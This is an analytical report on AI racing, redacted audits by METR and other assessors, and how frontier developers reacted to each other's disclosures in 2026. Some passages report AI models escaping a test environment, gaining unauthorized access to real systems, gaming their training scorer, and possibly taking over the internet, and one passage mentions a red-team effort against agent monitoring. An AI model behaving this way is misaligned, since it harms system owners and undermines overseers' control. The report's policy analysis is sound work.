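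But the index alone doesn't settle the matter, because Bot Mutiny reports that METR's figure ranged from 1.1, or hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR says this lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. To choose between these explanations, a skeptical reader would want the other evidence METR saw, but most of the best evidence is missing. Anthropic also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz, so readers can see the conclusion that there were none but not the reasons for it.

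The missing evidence might not have settled the disagreement either. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Chan and Huamani report that METR's staff disagreed among themselves and that the redactions limited how much detail they could give. If people who saw everything disagreed, outsiders might have found errors in the reasoning or better ways to interpret the data, but they can't do so from the public version.

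Anthropic does not seem to have used its redactions simply to avoid embarrassment, since METR was able to say that the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration and to publish the figure of 1.97. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* says that in the private version, Anthropic had put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely to be too high than too low. An assessor can therefore correct a company's public account by releasing a single number, without revealing how the company does its research.

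### The letter to Parliament

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 asking it to explain the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), giving two reasons for removing the information: it was highly commercially sensitive, and it could accelerate other developers. White refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Anthropic regards this as a trade-off and is still assessing it.

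White's two reasons are hard to separate, because a company that didn't care about racing would still want to hide commercially valuable research from competitors and would probably remove much the same passages. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the redactions how much Anthropic was trying to slow the race and how much it was protecting its lead. The motive may not matter much for racing, since a rival can't copy a method it can't see.

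The second reason also explains the refusal to publish the evidence better than the refusal to show it to the committee. A parliamentary committee doesn't train AI models, and showing it the evidence in confidence would create some risk of a leak, but much less risk than publication. White did not offer a private reading or explain why one would be unsafe. The letter praises Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but does not propose that the institute check METR's reasoning.

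White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and it may not have minded investors reading that its models were improving twice as fast as before. A suspicious rival could reasonably wonder whether the acceleration was exaggerated, and Anthropic's agreement would not resolve that doubt.

### Checking the assessor

The evidence in a report also helps readers judge the people who wrote it. Cotra argued in September that if evaluators investigate a company and report only a general verdict, nobody can tell whether they investigated well. A company could then choose overly friendly evaluators without anyone noticing. Cotra accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to trust every difficult scientific judgment as well. In Cotra's view, METR's report on the Hugging Face incident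 came close to this standard, and a careful reader could interpret it about as well as Cotra could. The November assessment, which came six weeks after Cotra's article, was much further from that standard.

Removing evidence from a report matters most when the report is meant to reassure. In the earlier example, company A puts the chance that B tests fully at 40 percent, and will stop cutting its own tests only if that chance rises above 50 percent. Suppose a rigorous assessor passes 90 percent of companies that test fully and 20 percent of those that don't. If A can see from the evidence that the assessor was rigorous, a pass raises its estimate to 75 percent. If the evidence is missing, and A thinks the assessor is equally likely to be a lenient one who passes everybody, a pass raises its estimate to only 51 percent. If A were slightly more suspicious of the assessor, a pass would not raise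 its estimate above 50 percent, and A would keep cutting its tests.

Removing capability information from a report makes it harder for rivals to copy or overtake the assessed company, but it also gives them less reason to believe good news about that company. Alarming news depends less on published evidence, because a nervous competitor may prefer to assume it is true. A heavily redacted report can therefore still alarm rivals while doing much less to reassure them, which is unhelpful if the aim is to reduce racing.

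How bad the problem is depends on the subject. METR now proposes that developers let it study three things: whether their internal incidents point to worse misalignment that training may have hidden, whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much automation is speeding up research. For the first two, METR could often publish what staff did, what the monitors missed and how the company responded without revealing much about how the company trains its models. Some of those details might help attackers, but they would be of limited use to a rival building a stronger model. Research automation is a capability, so the most convincing evidence about it is also the most sensitive.

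### Terms for assessors inside a company

Embedded assessors, who have access like an employee's, see the most sensitive evidence. METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a proposal from the research organization GovAI. One person spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. In the second assessment, staff from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

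In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. The company also works with SecureBio and Accenture, but evaluators other than METR get less access and more limited rights to publish.

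OpenAI announced its terms a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The two arrangements are similar on the main point, since in both the assessor decides whether to publish and the company can redact. OpenAI's makes it easier to check a conclusion because it involves four organizations, and the others may notice if one is too lenient. However, assessors with separate scopes may never examine the same question. Anthropic's gives more of the work to a single team, which can follow a problem from one department to another but has no comparable assessor to contradict it.

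How much an assessor can publish depends on what counts as sensitive. When METR began its study of Anthropic's research speed in August, Anthropic could redact anything non-public. Under the narrower October terms, most of the missing evidence might still have been redacted. Anthropic names computing power and training as examples of information too commercially sensitive to publish, and an assessor has to discuss both to explain why research is speeding up.

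*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes stricter rules. Assessors would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter, covering their evidence, their doubts and any recommendations the company had not yet followed. The company would see the report first and have a narrowly defined right to redact it, but the assessor would keep editorial control, so the company couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. The company would then publish a plan for dealing with the recommendations. It would also have to give the assessor a reason for refusing any request for information.

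The proposal goes further than either company's terms, but it can't remove the conflict over capability information. A definition that protects everything useful to competitors would cover much of the evidence in the November assessment. Narrowing the definition to specific methods would let assessors publish more evidence, but rivals would also learn more about a company's progress. GovAI's proposed rule against suppressing unfavorable findings solves a different problem, because Anthropic did allow METR to publish unfavorable conclusions.

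Embedded assessors could also pass information to rivals without publishing anything. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and people who have seen one company's research plans could accidentally reveal something at the other, for example through the questions they ask. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests supervising assessors, limiting what they can take off the premises, and making them wait before they take certain other jobs. An outsider could also steal secrets from the assessor. METR disclosed two security incidents in August. Attackers stole a key for using public AI models and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but an assessor that holds several frontier developers' secrets is an attractive target.

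### Redacting without losing the conclusion

The easiest remedy is for assessors to say how a redaction affects their conclusions. GovAI proposes that they indicate whether any redaction is material, and METR already does something similar. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR noted only the removals it thought highly relevant. In November, it had the right to say whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR says the companion review of Anthropic's risk report likewise describes every redaction important to the review's conclusions.

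Such statements show readers where to be careful, but they don't replace the evidence. METR found it hard even to describe some of the November redactions without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. The statements also depend on the assessor's judgment of what is important, which is one thing a skeptical reader wants to check.

It would help more if assessors also said which way the missing evidence pointed. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case for acceleration than it could publish, while a more cautious reader might notice METR's warning that the evidence had several interpretations. METR could settle this by giving two estimates, one based on everything it saw and one based only on what it published. If both were close to 2, readers would know that the redactions hardly mattered. If the public evidence alone gave 1.4, the gap would show readers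 how much the full estimate depended on evidence they couldn't check.

Stating how missing evidence affected a safety finding would reveal almost nothing to competitors. For example, an assessor could write that the missing evidence made it less confident in a company's monitoring without revealing how the company trains its models. But a similar statement about a research speed finding would itself be capability information, so the company might well want to remove that too.

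Another remedy is to show the full version to somebody who isn't a competitor. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and thinks Congress should obtain the full version, if necessary by subpoena. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that serious concerns a company leaves unresolved go to its board and, eventually, to a government body. A government institute or a second assessor could also read the complete evidence and publish a short statement on whether the conclusion was reasonable. The confidential channel in Ding's model uses the same principle. In the example of A and B, an independent second reading could restore much of the confidence lost when the evidence was removed. This works only if rivals trust the second reader, and a foreign developer might not trust an American or British agency.

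Delay could replace some redactions. A figure on this month's training is much more useful to a competitor now than it will be in a year, especially when models are improving quickly. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay could therefore be better for readers than its right to redact, provided the full text is eventually published. But rivals can't use old evidence to check whether a company is keeping a promise now. An assessor could publish its conclusion immediately and the evidence a year later. Once the evidence was out, readers could judge how sound the conclusion had been and decide how far to trust the assessor's next one before seeing the evidence for it.

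## How rivals reacted to disclosures in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, frontier developers' best-documented reactions to news about one another followed a company's own announcement, a rumor and a run of security incidents, not an audit summary. In the clearest case, one company's account of a failure led a rival to look for similar failures of its own, which is the opposite of racing. In each case, outsiders don't know what the rival had planned before it heard the news, so they can't tell how much its pace changed.

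### Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's access program

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and launched Project Glasswing to help defenders patch the affected systems. A week later, OpenAI expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that gives vetted security workers models with fewer restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the program would grow to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Participants in the highest tiers could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refuses fewer requests for legitimate security work.

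The timing made this look like a reply, and SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026) presented the new model as OpenAI's answer to Mythos. In an interview that Ding cites, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's announcement "fear-based marketing".

But OpenAI's program was two months older than Anthropic's April 7 announcement. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) is dated February 5, the day OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex. Altman described that model as the company's first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity under its safety policy (Fortune, 2026). In April OpenAI said it was preparing for stronger models, due over the next few months. GPT-5.4-Cyber needed extra training, so OpenAI had probably started work on it before April 7. Anthropic's announcement may still have affected when OpenAI announced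 the program's expansion, or how large the expansion was.

OpenAI's expansion of the program would not be evidence of racing even if Mythos were the only reason for it. The program mainly changes who can use existing models, not how soon OpenAI develops new ones. Its purpose is to help defenders fix flaws before attackers find them, so in Ding's model it belongs with the defenders' response to a warning. Rushing the checks on applicants to keep up with Anthropic would be different, since a permissive model in the wrong hands is dangerous, but the number of people admitted can't show whether OpenAI did that.

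GPT-5.5 is a better candidate for a reaction to Anthropic's disclosure. OpenAI released it about 16 days after the Mythos announcement, going by the dates in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). The announcement can't have led OpenAI to build the model, because that takes months and OpenAI was already referring to an upcoming release on April 14. It could have led OpenAI to cut the last weeks of testing. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's disclosure changed OpenAI's release schedule. Answering that would require knowing what release date OpenAI had in mind on April 6.

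Altman's remark is also inconclusive. An executive who sincerely thinks a warning is marketing has little reason to hurry, but an alarmed one might also call it marketing to reassure customers.

### A rumor about the Navier–Stokes problem

The strongest evidence that a developer will chase news of progress comes from mathematics. Ding cites OpenAI's own report that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough outside the company. This famous problem asks whether solutions to the equations that describe fluid flow always stay smooth in three dimensions.

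OpenAI itself says that a rumor prompted its effort, so the cause doesn't have to be inferred from the order of events. It might still have tried the problem soon without the rumor. The reaction was much faster than a yearly audit cycle, and it supports Askell and colleagues' argument that secrecy doesn't keep rivals calm.

The episode is much weaker evidence about audits, because the news was about progress and contained no safety information. A mathematical problem is also an unusually clear target. If somebody else has nearly solved it, a company knows exactly what to attempt and has reason to believe it can be done. An audit summary seldom gives a rival such a precise goal, though a finding that a model could do something specific and new would come close. Moving mathematicians and computing power to a new problem also need not shorten safety testing. OpenAI's account therefore shows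 that a company can start pursuing a rival's result within days, but not that careless work follows.

### The slowdowns of August 2026

In August, by contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported slowing part of their training after AI models had broken into real computer systems.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a sealed test environment, in the Hugging Face incident |
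| July 30 | Anthropic reports three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems |
| August 4 | The UK's AI Security Institute reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during a test |
| August 7 | OpenAI determines that its unreleased model Astra may have critical cyber capabilities, and slows work on it |
| August 18 | OpenAI reports a two-week pause in some training |
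| August 26 | METR publishes its investigation of the Hugging Face incident |
| August 31 | Anthropic reports that it paused some training for several weeks |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for slower gains in capability, and Altman and Elon Musk agree |
| September 18 | Chatbot subscribers sue four developers |
| November 5 | METR publishes its estimate of Anthropic's research speed |
| November 30 | Amodei reveals that Anthropic has delayed training its next model |

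Both companies paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company stopped this training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on August 18. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

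OpenAI gave three reasons for the slowdown, none of which is an outside report. They were the Hugging Face incident, early evidence about Astra, and rapid progress in its internal research. According to Fortune (2026), the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident underscored the urgency. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI's safety policy already required it to hold back a model with critical cyber capabilities until the right safeguards were ready. So part of the slowdown came from OpenAI applying its own policy to its own test results.

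The best example of one company's disclosure changing a rival's behavior comes from Anthropic. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says that OpenAI's disclosure prompted its own investigation in July. On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents of its own. It then paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning. Companies seldom credit a competitor for their own safety work, so this account is more believable than most explanations they give of their motives.

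OpenAI had disclosed a failure rather than progress, and Anthropic could use the news because it tests its models in similar ways. Krieger similarly found that drug companies learn most from the failure of a drug like their own. This is encouraging for audits because auditors could report such failures too. But OpenAI disclosed a dramatic incident, and a less dramatic finding about a weak test environment might not have had the same effect.

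Some of Anthropic's slowdowns did not follow a disclosure. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to trick the system that scored it. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, after finding that it was producing tasks faster than it could check them. It flagged more than a tenth of the tasks as faulty. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. A researcher who looked only at August would wrongly conclude that the July incidents started the change.

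Outside assessors played a smaller part. METR's publication of its Hugging Face investigation can't have caused either pause, because it came eight days after OpenAI reported its pause, and Anthropic's had also begun by then. The AI Security Institute's report of August 4 may have mattered more, because Anthropic lists it among the events it was responding to. But in that case the outside test was itself the incident, so the report's effect can't be separated from the incident's.

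### The calls to slow the whole industry

METR's report may have had more influence on the next step, Amodei's September 12 call for a slowdown. One reason Amodei gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and the other was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei linked to METR's investigation when describing how the agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", and warned that more capable agents might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months. The report supplied part of this description, but Amodei would have known about the incident and Anthropic's own progress without it.

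Altman and Musk backed Amodei's call to slow AI development the same day (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). Amodei had also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-level access, and by September 16 OpenAI had made the same commitment (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). OpenAI acted on it in November by naming its assessors. This is one of the few cases in which a developer matched a rival's openness within days, although it matched a public promise rather than an audit summary.

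The September statements have other explanations. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, quit the industry and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Members of Congress were also promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill after the summer's incidents, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Executives who expect a law have good reason to propose one they find acceptable.

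Anthropic also had a commercial reason to propose a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to sell shares when Amodei made the proposal. A slowdown that kept the companies in the same order would suit the leader, however sincere its chief executive was. Commercial interest explains Altman's and Musk's support less well, because their companies were behind. They might have hoped that a slowdown would hold the leader back the most, or they might have been as worried as Amodei.

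Meanwhile, the companies were speeding up. In September, Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described OpenAI's chief scientist as hoping for an industry slowdown while the company explained how AI was speeding up its research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). A company in a prisoner's dilemma can want everyone to slow down and still gain by speeding up, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy.

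A developer can also pause during a period when it is speeding up overall. At the end of November, Amodei revealed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and was not reacting to an incident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial when leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If Anthropic's lead were three months, it would have given up nearly half of it. But a company that had doubled its pace could stop completely for six weeks and still make about one and a half times its previous progress over half a year.

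In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) believes that such examples influence competitors through recruitment. In his account, Anthropic's new hires tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and those companies then take more interest in it. If so, audit summaries could help by giving candidates firmer evidence than a company's reputation. Amodei also admits that being ahead accelerates the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is a poor trade, because Anthropic draws others into a capability race in order to lead them towards a safety standard that is still too low. Neither essay measures the two effects.

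### The antitrust suit

On September 18, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown.

Much like anyone studying race dynamics, the court has to work out why companies acted alike, because doing so doesn't break American antitrust law unless they agreed to it. The executives could have reached the same view because they had all followed the same incidents. Similar statements made on the same day could result from an agreement, one leader imitating another, or several leaders reacting to the same news.

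The suit could also make future evidence harder to get. If one company slowed down because an audit had reassured it about another, its lawyers would now have a reason to advise against saying so. A summary confirming that every company had slowed might look like a way to police a secret agreement. Government approval would reduce that danger, and Amodei accepts in his plan that some forms of coordination will need it. He had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman said safety work need not wait for one, according to the Associated Press.

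### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Developers' safety frameworks partly record how they react to each other. Thirteen organizations had published frameworks by October 2025. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), at least six of the thirteen referred, openly or implicitly, to the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose.

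| Company | What its framework said in October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then press for US regulation |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It would announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer |
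| Google DeepMind | It could adjust security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | A model reached its "critical" threshold only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft and Amazon | They considered how much a model added to other available tools, which might include rivals' models |

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting the government. Anthropic widened that exception in October 2024, and OpenAI added its own exception clause in April 2025. Google DeepMind, by contrast, removed a line in September 2025 saying that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them. The wording may have changed again, since Anthropic has revised its policy and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise its own.

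The argument for these clauses is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, strict safeguards on a company's own model cost money and protect almost nobody. Williams and colleagues reply that aviation regulators would hardly let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They also say that a company can use such a clause responsibly only after establishing that the rival's model has passed the danger threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would not meaningfully raise the total risk.

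Companies struggle to tell whether even their own models have passed the threshold for stricter protection. Anthropic had not yet determined this for Claude Opus 4 when it released the model. A company also often can't see a competitor's safeguards, and may conclude that they are weak because it knows little about them. Misjudging either a competitor's model or its safeguards gives the company an excuse to do less.

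An audit summary of B could replace this guesswork. If the auditors reported that B's safeguards had withstood three weeks of attack, A could no longer plausibly claim that B was less careful, so it could not use its clause. If they reported that B's model could carry out serious cyberattacks and that they had broken its safeguards in two days, A would have evidence for the first two checks. A could then use an honest report of B's carelessness to help justify being careless too. If B removed either finding before publication, A would be back to guessing.

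Anthropic's clause could apply before a rival released anything, because it covered a developer on track to pass a threshold soon. Findings about a rival's internal models would be some of the best evidence that it was on track. Publishing those findings would also give every competitor the same excuse to lower its safeguards, on the same day. Williams and colleagues fear both a sudden collapse of this kind, in which one careless developer leads many others to lower their safeguards together, and a slow decline through many small adjustments.

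The argument for these clauses is weakest on the third check. Suppose A has 300 million users and its safeguards fail once a year for every 2 million of them, causing 150 harmful accidents. B has 100 million users and one failure for every 500,000, causing 200. If A relaxed its safeguards until they failed once for every 600,000 users, they would still be stronger than B's, but A's accidents would rise to 500 and the total would double from 350 to 700. The clause makes more sense when the threat is a determined attacker who will choose the weakest model. Even then, an attacker might do more harm with two models that have different strengths than with either alone. So an audit of B can't justify a change at A unless somebody also examines what that change would do.

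Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) describes a later statement in which critics cited this decision.

A company that has promised unconditionally to pause must do so whatever its rivals do, so an audit of a rival shouldn't change its plans. Without that promise, its plans depend much more on what it believes about its rivals. An audit summary could then persuade it to wait by confirming that the others had slowed, or to continue by revealing that they had not. Anthropic has since chosen to slow down, with a six-week delay. But rivals can't plan around a choice they learn about afterwards, and an auditor can check a promise but not a choice the company has yet to make.

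### What a sound test would need

Researchers would need to know each company's plans from before an audit summary was published to measure whether the summary changed the pace of a race. Companies could file dated plans every month with an auditor or government office that kept them confidential. Each plan would list the expected start dates of major training runs, the computing power for each project, and the days of testing and intended release date for each model. If OpenAI had filed such a plan on April 1, 2026, anyone with access could have checked whether GPT-5.5 was released earlier or tested for fewer days than planned after the Mythos announcement.

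Companies might file misleading plans to look careful, for example by listing a late release date and then releasing earlier. Assessors could check the plans against chip orders and instructions to staff, which are hard to fake. Embedded assessors are well placed to do this, since Anthropic has already given METR its internal forecasts.

Plans alone aren't enough, because projects speed up and slow down for many reasons. Researchers also need a comparison group, and there are too few frontier companies to set some aside for this, so they could compare projects instead. Suppose a summary revealed progress in cybersecurity, and a rival then moved its cybersecurity projects forward by 20 days on average and its other projects by 12. The estimated effect of the summary would be the extra 8 days. That estimate would be too high if the company had taken computing power from the other projects,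 because they would no longer show what would have happened without the summary.

Auditors could get a cleaner comparison by choosing publication dates at random. With several finished summaries, they could release some immediately and others two months later, and compare rivals' plans in the meantime. Jin and Leslie had much the same advantage in Los Angeles, where inspectors arrived at random times. Auditors could do this only with routine summaries, because urgent warnings can't be delayed.

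The small number of projects would still be a serious limit. If plans typically move by about 30 days for unrelated reasons, researchers would need around 140 independent projects per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average change of 10 days, or about 16 per group for a change of 30 days. A few developers can't supply 280 major training runs, and runs at the same company aren't fully independent. Tracking weekly changes in computing power or testing staff would provide more data, but a first study could probably detect only large effects.

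A test based on release dates would also miss racing with models that companies use only internally. A company could respond to a reassuring summary by testing for a month longer before release, while its researchers used the same model from the first day to build the next one. Customers would see more caution even though the company was still racing. Anthropic's new rule is aimed at this problem. According to Lotz, the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models' capabilities. To reveal internal racing, the filed plans would have to include the date when each model enters internal use, what staff may use it for, and how much computing power it gets.
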